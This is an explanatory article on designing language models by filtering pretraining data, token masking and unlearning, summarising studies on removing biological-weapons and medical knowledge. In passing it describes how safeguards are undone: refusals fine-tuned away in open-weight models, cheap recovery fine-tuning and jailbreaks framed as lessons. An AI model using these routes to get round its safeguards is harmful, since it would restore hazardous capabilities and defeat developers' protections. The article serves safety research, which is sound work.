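# Designing language models by choosing what they learn and forget

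## What it means to design a model through its training

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. During training, a model learns how to assign these probabilities from examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer, so what it can do afterwards depends largely on which examples its developers chose. Designing a model through its training means choosing those examples deliberately. Developers decide what the model reads and what to withhold. They can also write new material for it and try to remove unwanted knowledge it has already learned.

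### How a language model is made

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight (the two words mean nearly the same thing). Experiments on shaping models through their data mostly use small models, with about ten million to several billion parameters.

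Training starts from random parameters. The program takes a passage from the training data, computes a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and checks how much probability went to the token that really stood there. An algorithm then nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the real token more probable, and the program moves on to the next passage. The measure of progress is the loss, the model's average prediction error. For a text of T tokens,

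loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, a token at one in a hundred adds 4.6, and a token of which the model was certain adds nothing.

Since the loss is an average over a text, a developer can compute it separately for each subject, and a higher loss on a subject means the model knows less about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured their models' loss on medical articles and separately on biology articles to see whether the models had lost medical knowledge and kept biology. They treated the loss only as a proxy. Because their method acts on the loss directly, loss alone could overstate how well it worked, so they also tested their largest models on exam questions.

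The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of open data, chiefly web text, mathematics, code and science. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text it is given but does not yet behave like an assistant.

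Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter stage in which the model keeps predicting documents, but from a mix the developers chose for a particular purpose. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the algorithm makes answers like those that human raters or an automatic check scored well more likely. "Fine-tuning" also refers to any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

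The training stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the token counts for two open models. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training; for Olmo 3 the figures are 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion. The midtraining figures differ so much partly because the term covers whatever intermediate stages a developer chose to run. In both models, pretraining and midtraining together account for more than 99 per cent of the training tokens. These counts don't measure how much each stage influences the model, but Rathi and Radford summarise a good deal of research when they write that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that post-training draws them out in a form people can use. If that is right, a developer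 who wants a model to lack some piece of knowledge should look first at its pretraining data.

Training stages are not sharply separated, because the same text can appear in any of them. The pretraining mix of Instella-MoE, for example, already contains curated material in the style of fine-tuning examples. Stages differ in when the model trains on a text and how much other text it trains on alongside it.

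### Knowledge, skill and disposition

Developers may want to change a model's knowledge, skills or dispositions, and a method that works on one may fail on another. Knowledge is information that the model can supply or use, such as which drugs a patient should not take together. A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure, such as finding the fault in a program the model has never seen. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. A model can know how to do something without being disposed to do it, just as a person who knows how to pick a lock may have no inclination to pick one.

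In the LessWrong post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (scasper, 2023) made nearly the same distinction between facts, skills and tendencies, though he added skills only after a reader pointed out that they were missing. He also noticed that researchers who edited a model's parameters had mostly changed single facts, while those who altered its internal activity as it ran had mostly changed tendencies. He knew of little work on editing skills. The word "capability", which is common in this literature, covers both knowledge and skill. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines it as the ability to perform a particular type of task.

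Knowledge is the easiest of the three to control through the training data, because it tends to be concentrated in texts that a classifier can recognise. Medical facts, for example, are mostly in medical writing. Skills are spread across a wider range of texts. Data filtering removes text about a subject from the training data before the model sees it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsettled whether this can limit a capability that is closely intertwined with a useful one, as offensive hacking is with defensive cybersecurity. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises the further difficulty that a model may rebuild a missing capability by recombining harmless knowledge it still has.

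Adding a skill looks easier than removing one. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers midtrained a model on up to 500 billion tokens rich in software-engineering material, then gave it and the original model the same fine-tuning. The midtrained model did better on every coding benchmark. In a test of the base models that required rebuilding files exactly, the original rebuilt none and the midtrained model rebuilt 26.8 per cent. The developers traced most of that gain to records of line-by-line changes to code, which raised the score from about 1 per cent to 30 in a separate comparison on 10 billion tokens.

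The distinction matters in practice when a developer wants to change a model's dispositions. A model trained on little abusive text produces less of it, but Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which such a model was also harder to train to respond properly when a user brought up abusive material. Filtering had removed some of the model's knowledge of abuse as well as its tendency to produce it, and developers usually want to remove only the tendency. Rathi and Radford did not find this problem when they filtered out medical text, so it may be limited to toxicity and similar content.

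### Predictable and controllable

Designing a model, as opposed to merely training one, seems to require that the model be predictable and controllable. A model is predictable if its makers can say beforehand what it will do. It is controllable if a change in training has the intended effect and little else.

A model is predictable in a weak sense if we can forecast its loss on medical articles, and in a stronger sense if we can forecast how it will treat a frightened patient in a situation its training data never covered. People who deploy models most need the second kind of forecast, which is about how the model generalises.

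Researchers need to measure both what a model lacks and what it keeps. They call the subject or skill that the model should lack the forget domain, and everything that it should keep the retain domain. Within the retain domain, subjects close to the forget domain matter most because they are the most likely to suffer. Roland and colleagues define the aim formally by dividing the training data into a core set D₁ and further sets D₂ to D_N, one for each capability that might need restricting. A capability profile S lists the sets whose content the model should master, and it always includes D₁. The task is to produce, for any profile S, a model with a low loss on every set in S and a high loss on every set outside it. Casper put the aim less formally, saying that a model without the knowledge that would help a bioterrorist should still pass a school biology exam. For safety and because computing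 power is limited, experiments often use a harmless subject, called a proxy domain, in place of a dangerous one, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine.

A developer can have one of these properties without the other. A developer can predict that a model trained on the whole biomedical literature will know some virology, but may not be able to remove the virology and spare the vaccine research. The opposite case is harder to notice, because the developer filters the data, sees the intended drop, and misses a loss elsewhere. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes such losses in a model of 11.5 million parameters trained on a small synthetic corpus. The model had to learn when a character's name should override the pronoun that was more frequent overall. Filtering the corpus could destroy this rule without removing any examples of it, and the change did not show in the loss curve. Whether large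 models lose rules in the same way is unknown, but the experiment is a reason not to treat a healthy average loss as proof that a filter did "little else".

Neither property is close to secure yet. *Open Technical Problems* calls the general relationship between training data, model architecture and emergent capabilities unclear. Progress is also slow because experiments on pretraining data are expensive and take a long time to produce results, a challenge listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An engineer who can afford only one full run has little opportunity to learn from mistakes.

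### Safeguards added to a finished model

Developers add many of the safeguards on current assistants after pretraining, and some of these are outside the model. A developer can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Refusal training, a part of post-training, shows the model examples of declining harmful requests. Separate classifiers can inspect users' messages and the model's answers, and block either. Roland and colleagues point out that such refusals and filters restrict the output but leave the underlying capability intact. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this suppression, and contrast it with removal, after which no method of questioning or retraining should be able to bring the capability out.

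Suppression has a poor record against determined users. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition whose participants found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems, though it also says developers have greatly increased the effort an attack requires. An attacker hardly needs an exploit for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals.

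Training is not always the better place to intervene. Data filtering relies on finding nearly all the relevant text, and a developer who discovers a gap afterwards has to pay for another training run, whereas an external filter can be changed at any time. Siddiqui and colleagues add that rules outside the model can sometimes provide a guarantee, for example that it will never operate a bank account because of an untrusted message. No choice of training data can guarantee this. They want developers to use all the layers together.

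Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a model with good dispositions needs gaps in its knowledge, because good conduct depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. This convincingly explains how refusals fail today, but it does not show that removing knowledge is a workable alternative, because so much hazardous knowledge is also useful, as they acknowledge.

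### Origins of the idea

Developers were filtering training text well before anyone proposed to design what a model knows. Early filtering targeted toxic text, such as insults and slurs, and Rathi and Radford cite about a dozen relevant studies, the earliest from 2019. By 2023 some researchers had turned from deleting bad text to labelling it. *DETER* (2026), a paper on making a subject hard to retrain into a model, credits Korbak and colleagues with finding that conditional training works particularly well. In conditional training, the model learns from both good and bad text, labelled as such, and the developer then asks it for only the good kind.

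In a post of 5 December 2023, Casper shifted attention from tone to knowledge. He proposed that models in high-stakes settings should know only what their intended use requires, and he called such models "safely scoped". Developers could use a whitelist, which would leave the model incapable of anything outside its task, or a blacklist, which would remove particular dangerous subjects. Casper thought careful choice of training data was underrated, but he warned that a model might still learn harmful things from text that looks innocent, and that a model trained on very restricted data might be too weak to be worth using.

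Later work has mostly followed the blacklist approach, trying to remove one subject from an otherwise general model. *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, did this for knowledge that could help in making biological weapons. The group observed that other developers who report filtering their data do not describe their methods or give any precise measure of the effect. In February 2026 Rathi and Radford named this aim "capability shaping", which they define as selectively reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones. This is controllability in the sense above, but it is limited to removing capabilities and does not address dispositions. The *Singapore Consensus* now ranks curating training data as the safeguard hardest to remove from an open-weight model, but concedes that researchers do not yet understand which capabilities it works for.

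How hard a change is to remove depends a good deal on the stage at which it is made. Researchers usually test this with recovery fine-tuning, in which they fine-tune the model on the domain it was meant to forget and measure how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. The table includes unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge, and synthetic documents, which a model writes to resemble ordinary training data and to teach a chosen fact or value.

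| Stage | Intervention | What it changes | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Filtering out documents or single tokens | Knowledge, and skills that depend on it | Only by teaching the subject afresh; *DETER* cites evidence that filtering can hold under extensive fine-tuning |
| Pretraining | Keeping a subject in a separate module of the network | Where the knowledge sits | Yes, by design: the developer switches the module on. With the module off, Roland and colleagues found about the same resistance to fine-tuning as after filtering |
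| Pretraining and midtraining | Adding text that teaches conduct or values | Disposition | In part; an earlier start generally makes the change more robust, according to work that *DETER* cites |
| Midtraining | Adding chosen documents, real or synthetic | Knowledge and skill | Possibly, by further training on a different mix, to judge by the very small model in *Natural Ungrokking* |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including refusal training | Chiefly disposition | Yes; further fine-tuning erodes it, as Siddiqui and colleagues note |
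| After training | Unlearning | Access to knowledge, and sometimes the knowledge itself | Usually; the *Singapore Consensus* puts the resistance of the best methods at several hundred steps of fine-tuning |
| Deployment | System prompts, input filters and output filters | Nothing in the parameters | Yes; anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out |

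## Filtering documents out of the pretraining data

A web corpus for pretraining holds hundreds of millions of documents, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of it has to build an automatic filter and decide how strict to make it. The most detailed public account of such filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons from a corpus, trained several models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing subject.

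### Defining the forget domain and collecting examples

EleutherAI defined the forget domain as the knowledge behind WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, written by specialists, about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. A company filtering a commercial model would have the harder task of deciding for itself which parts of virology to remove, and EleutherAI concedes that such boundaries usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

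The filter then needs labelled examples to learn from. WMDP supplies 24,453 papers from the forget domain and 66,360 on general biology. Almost all are scientific papers, but the web carries the same information in lectures, news stories and exam questions, where a classifier trained only on papers may miss it. So the researchers had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They had a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 ordinary web pages, and they added texts on law, economics, physics, chemistry and cybersecurity as examples of what to keep. The final training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them from the forget domain.

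### A keyword list, then a classifier

Running even a small neural network over 410 million documents takes a lot of compute, so the first stage is a plain text search. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 forget-domain papers, then kept those relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that are too common in general biology, EleutherAI kept only those with at least 40 per cent of their occurrences in forget-domain papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including some ordinary ones such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". Documents with fewer than two listed terms go straight into the training data, as 91.58 per cent of documents did in pretraining.

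The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that developers use for classifying text rather than writing it. After fine-tuning on the labelled examples, it scores each chunk of a flagged document between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores above a threshold. EleutherAI set the threshold at 0.0105, so low that a faint resemblance to the forget domain is enough to remove a document. At that setting, the two stages removed about 5 per cent of the midtraining documents. At a threshold of 0.5, they would have removed 2 per cent of the midtraining documents and 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents.

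The full two-stage pipeline used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training a model. Generating the rewritten examples accounted for about half of the pipeline's computation, and running the classifier for less than a third.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes:

recall = forget-domain documents removed / all forget-domain documents

precision = forget-domain documents removed / all documents removed

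Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 documents in a corpus belong to the forget domain, and a filter has 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision. It catches 980 of those 1,000 documents and misses 20. The 980 make up 44 per cent of everything it removes, so it removes about 2,227 documents, of which about 1,247 are harmless.

EleutherAI measured almost exactly these rates (98.21 and 44.02 per cent), but only for the keyword list, and it gives no such figures for the classifier. The precision also doesn't carry over to the web, because it depends on how common the forget domain is in the text being tested. More than a third of the test documents came from the forget domain, and a third of the harmless ones were web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. In the pretraining corpus, the list flagged 8.42 per cent of documents. If 1 per cent of that corpus belonged to the forget domain,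 the list would remove 8,420 of every 100,000 documents to catch about 980, so its precision would be roughly 12 per cent.

A stricter filter removes more harmless text, and a looser one misses more of the forget domain. EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little. If 1 per cent of the 410 million documents are again assumed to belong to the forget domain, even a filter with 98 per cent recall would leave about 82,000 of them in the corpus. Whether that matters may depend on the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

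The group's samples of removed documents show that, even with the classifier in place, the filter wrongly threw out an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled in 2020, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Mentions of the pandemic often caused such errors. Other removals, such as a study of patients with hepatitis B, are harder to call errors but are still a loss. Rathi and Radford reduce these losses by filtering single tokens rather than whole documents.

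### Replacing the text and training the models

Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone. EleutherAI therefore trained its filtered models on the remaining data slightly more than once, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. One training run took about five days on 128 specialised chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost 476,000 dollars.

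The group compared two main settings. The "strong filter" uses only the keyword list and removes every document it flags, which is 8.42 per cent in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in midtraining. The "weak filter" is the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it adds the classifier, which returns many flagged documents to the training data, so the filter removes 4.96 per cent. In midtraining the group also replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the training data would still contain about as much science.

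The forget-domain scores in the table come from WMDP-Bio questions asked without showing the model the answer options. A model that guessed would score 25 per cent. MMLU is an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Forget domain | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
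| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list (strong filter) | Keyword list | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list (weak filter) | List and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Keyword list | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered the forget-domain score to about the level of guessing, although the models kept more of their lead over chance when they could see the answer options. General scores hardly changed. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, and part of that drop is presumably intended because MMLU includes virology. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent improvement in the average comes from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after brief fine-tuning on exam questions, so the gain is poor evidence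 that filtering helps a model. The group warns that removing this much text may have effects that standard benchmarks do not detect.

### How long the ignorance lasts

To test how easily the knowledge could be restored, EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the forget-domain papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of forget-domain text. It failed quickly even when EleutherAI fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

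The models' resistance had not broken down when the test ended at 10,000 steps, but that is not a great deal of training. EleutherAI points out that anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard costs under 100 dollars.

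That estimate assumes that a suitable dataset already exists, and EleutherAI hopes that the difficulty of making one will hinder attackers. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars, and a truly hazardous collection might take rarer expertise to assemble. If this is right, filtering protects an open-weight model mainly by forcing an attacker to find the removed text again, so the protection depends on how scarce that text is. Filtering doesn't help when someone puts the text into the prompt, because the filtered models could still use information given there. EleutherAI tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology, but this didn't work.

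### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried a similar approach in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, with a wider forget domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version without refusal training wrote the harmful examples by answering hazardous exam questions, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering school and college science questions.

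They then compared six ways of recognising harmful text. The method that needed the least compute searched for a list of names. Another compared the loss of two models on each document, one of them specialised in harmful material, and flagged the document if the specialised model predicted it much better. The most accurate method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of the forbidden content and ask whether a document contained it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus.

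Using Sonnet to recheck the small model's selections did not reduce the trained model's hazardous knowledge at all, although combining the two classifiers should have worked even better. The hazardous-knowledge score rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which they had ranked the classifiers. The same problem could affect any filter chosen this way, because developers can measure precision and recall only on labelled documents, which may differ from the unlabelled corpus they need to filter.

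Anthropic chose to use the small classifier alone. At its preferred threshold, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Anthropic reports this as a 33 per cent reduction, which is correct only for the margin above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That margin fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

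By the same measure, EleutherAI's strong filter removed 42 per cent of the margin on multiple-choice questions, and its weak filter removed half. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. Both experiments found real reductions with little measured downside, though in both the models still did better than chance when they could see the answer options. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the reduction would survive recovery fine-tuning.

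### Filtering protein sequences

Filtering should work best where the labels are nearly perfect, as they are for the data used to train protein language models. These models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words and learn to fill in hidden amino acids. Researchers use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can leave out viral proteins without a keyword list.

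Maiwald and colleagues trained models of this kind with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others with a set of viral proteins removed. The removed sets ranged from the proteins of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms. Filtering raised loss on viral proteins at every model size, while loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's.

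The gap on viral proteins also widened as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the models trained without viral data improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations, compared with 99 per cent as much on non-viral proteins. This is encouraging evidence that larger models will not simply work out what a filter has withheld, but the researchers trained each model only once, and one family, the retroviruses, accounts for most of the effect.

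Recovery fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than 80 dollars even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant sequences are in the public domain, so there is little protection here from the scarcity of data that EleutherAI relies on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers of such models may also have to control access to the models or the data.

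### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems* reports the same pattern. Filters targeting whole fields of science or engineering have produced durable safeguards, but those targeting toxicity, compliance with harmful requests or niche scientific topics have not.

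EleutherAI tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data of one of them. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to get it to comply by including examples of compliance in the prompt.

The group's explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a model that has missed those documents cannot supply it. A rude or compliant answer requires no particular information, and any model that can write a polite sentence has most of what it needs to write an insult. The researchers who built the 1.7-billion-parameter models had proposed that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. EleutherAI accepts this for dispositions but not for knowledge.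 This view fits the results so far, though the evidence on dispositions comes from small models.

It is less clear how narrow a filtered topic can be. In the protein study's 650-million-parameter model, removing only the viruses that infect humans, 0.11 per cent of the data, had almost two thirds of the effect of the widest filter. The damage stayed largely within the families that the researchers had removed. Narrow filtering may therefore work when neighbouring material does little to help the model learn what was removed. Texts on neighbouring scientific topics probably help more than proteins from unrelated viruses do, because authors explain, cite and summarise one another's work.

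### What developers disclose

Filtering is common in commercial models, according to Maiwald and colleagues, who cite the reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. It is much harder to find out how well it works. OpenAI said in the document accompanying its 2025 release of the gpt-oss models that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But *Open Technical Problems* cites a study that found the filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, and criticizes such documents for often omitting how much data the developer removed and how much computation went into the filter. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's filter was looser than EleutherAI's or whether the method works less well on a stronger model.

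In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said companies say little about data filtering because they want to protect their methods from competitors and worry about copyright claims over their training data. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. Anthropic's post is more open than most, but it reports an experiment rather than how a released Claude model was trained.

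More recent documents show little change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus. It gives no error rates and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Makers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open measured how much worse it became at predicting viral mutations after filtering.

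Risk guidance has begun to rely on filtering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it one of the most durable defences available and says it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. The claim about performance is slightly stronger than the evidence, which shows no large drop on the benchmarks that researchers chose to run. The framework also recommends against relying on filtering alone.

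### When useful and dangerous knowledge are the same

Filters sort documents by subject, so they can't account for who will ask the model for the information and why, even though the harm depends on both. An article about a flaw in a widely used program helps both the engineer who has to repair it and the criminal who wants to exploit it. Whatever its threshold, a filter has to keep the article for both of them or remove it entirely.

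Experiments suggest that the problem is real but manageable in biology. When Chen and colleagues tightened their filter too far, harmless chemistry and biology suffered most. They found a setting that spared both, but it left two thirds of the hazardous margin in place. EleutherAI removed more, but also lost medical research. Developers can choose a point on this trade-off but have so far been unable to avoid it.

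Filtering is likely to be harder for cybersecurity. Much of what an attacker needs is general programming skill, which a developer can't remove from a model whose customers use it to write software. The protein study also partly supports the concern that a model may rebuild a missing ability from harmless material. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which kept a clear lead, so the filter still had some effect. But if harmless material can restore this much ability with proteins, it can probably restore more with code.

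EleutherAI's partial reply is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get help that an anonymous member of the public would not. This works only while the company controls access to the model, so it can't help with open weights. It also works better for facts than for skills, because a database can supply a missing fact more easily than it can make up for missing practice. The objection therefore still largely holds for cybersecurity, where safeguards that take the user and the purpose into account look more promising than a filter.

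### The same tools can censor

The forget domain does not have to be dangerous. EleutherAI notes that its method can be applied to other subjects, and a government could replace the list of biological terms with the names of dissidents. The durability that makes filtering attractive would then make the censorship harder to undo. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre, users can see that the topic is restricted, and they can often get around the refusal. A model trained without any account of the massacre could not describe it, and its users might never learn that anything was missing.

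Filtering can also introduce bias unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues say filtering is difficult partly because content moderation can be culturally biased, the web has many languages, and whether a text is harmful depends on its context. EleutherAI trained its classifier only on English, and suspects this is why the classifier wrongly removed some translation exercises. In a multilingual corpus, such errors could leave a model with less knowledge of some countries than others.

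Political censorship by filtering may be difficult for technical reasons. If filtering works best on precise knowledge from a small share of documents, it should work poorly on a famous event that people mention in passing in millions of them. The model could also discuss the event if a user pasted in an account of it. But these obstacles offer little protection to the history of obscure events and persecuted minorities, which may survive in only a few documents.

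A better reply is that developers already choose their models' training data. Many leave out websites known for adult or toxic content, and most corpora are filtered for quality. Developers would still have that power if they gave up hazard filtering, so it is more useful to demand that they disclose what they remove. EleutherAI published its code and released its filtered models together with an unfiltered one, so anyone can compare their knowledge. It withheld the removed documents as a precaution, as any developer filtering for real hazards would have to, so outsiders can check the effects of such a filter more easily than each removal.

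## Filtering single tokens and suppressing a subject during pretraining

A document filter has to keep or discard each text as a whole, but many texts only touch on the forget domain. An article about growing vegetables without soil may mention salmonella in one sentence. Rathi and Radford measured how common this is in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, using medicine as their proxy domain. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their classifier labelled 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing these documents would discard about as much non-medical text as medical text and leave many medical passages in the rest of the corpus.

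Models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. A filter that works on single tokens could remove such phrases and keep the rest of the document.

### Masking tokens and removing them

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training algorithm ignores how well it predicts them. If mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, then, apart from a constant factor, training minimises

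−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The other method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so that the model never sees the original.

Masking leaves sentences intact, which helps the model predict the harmless words in them. But learning what the medical words mean may improve those predictions, so the model can still learn a little medicine. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

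### Labelling every token

Both methods need a label for every token in the corpus. A language model can easily judge whether a document is medical, but how to label millions of single tokens is less obvious. Rathi and Radford derived labels from the internal activity of an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, so a feature's activity on a token can indicate what the token is about.

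Rathi and Radford's autoencoder had about 16,000 features. One Claude model wrote a short description of each feature, and another classified each description as medical or not. Discarding features with unreliable descriptions left 600 medical ones. Rathi and Radford labelled a token as medical if at least two of these were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above their mean). They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more labels changed. This allows the whole phrase "insert the catheter" to count as medical, rather than only its last word.

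Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a smaller classifier. It combines the internal states of two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, because the words on either side determine whether "virus" means an illness or a computer program. With 224 million parameters in each direction, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. Even a version with 61 million in each direction scored 0.880, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that EleutherAI used to classify documents.

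The final classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in the error rate weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more text and training a larger model, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. The labels used to train the classifier can be crude, however. When every token inherited its document's label, the resulting classifier filtered only slightly less well.

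### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They defined medicine as information useful in a clinic, which included virology and neurology but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. They varied the share of filtered tokens from 3 to 50 per cent in models with 521 million parameters. For the same rise in loss on medical text, filtering tokens consistently harmed performance on biology less than filtering documents did.

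The researchers express the strength of a filter as a loss-matched compute slowdown. They train a filtered model with an amount of compute C and measure its loss on medical text. They then use their unfiltered models to estimate the smaller amount of compute, C′, at which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss. The slowdown is C/C′. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The model trained without medical tokens therefore had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

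The difference in loss is much less dramatic, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Take an invented example in which an unfiltered model's medical loss follows the power law

L(C) = k × C^(−0.05)

A 7,000-fold slowdown then multiplies the loss by 7,000^0.05, or about 1.56, and a 30-fold slowdown multiplies it by about 1.19. If the unfiltered model's loss were 2.0, token removal would raise it to 3.1 and document filtering to 2.4. The slowdown also depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were −0.025, the same 1.56-fold rise in loss would correspond to a slowdown of 49 million. Comparing slowdowns between subjects or between groups of models is therefore risky, because their exponents may differ.

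The 7,000 figure is also somewhat uncertain. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model would have used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to come from comparing the largest filtered model with an unfiltered one smaller than any in the series, which would mean extending the curve beyond the measurements.

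### Exams, answers and later training

Other tests confirm that the filtered models knew very little medicine. On Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, the largest models scored about as well as guessing, even with document filtering. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on the American exam and on the medical part of MMLU. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on other subjects.

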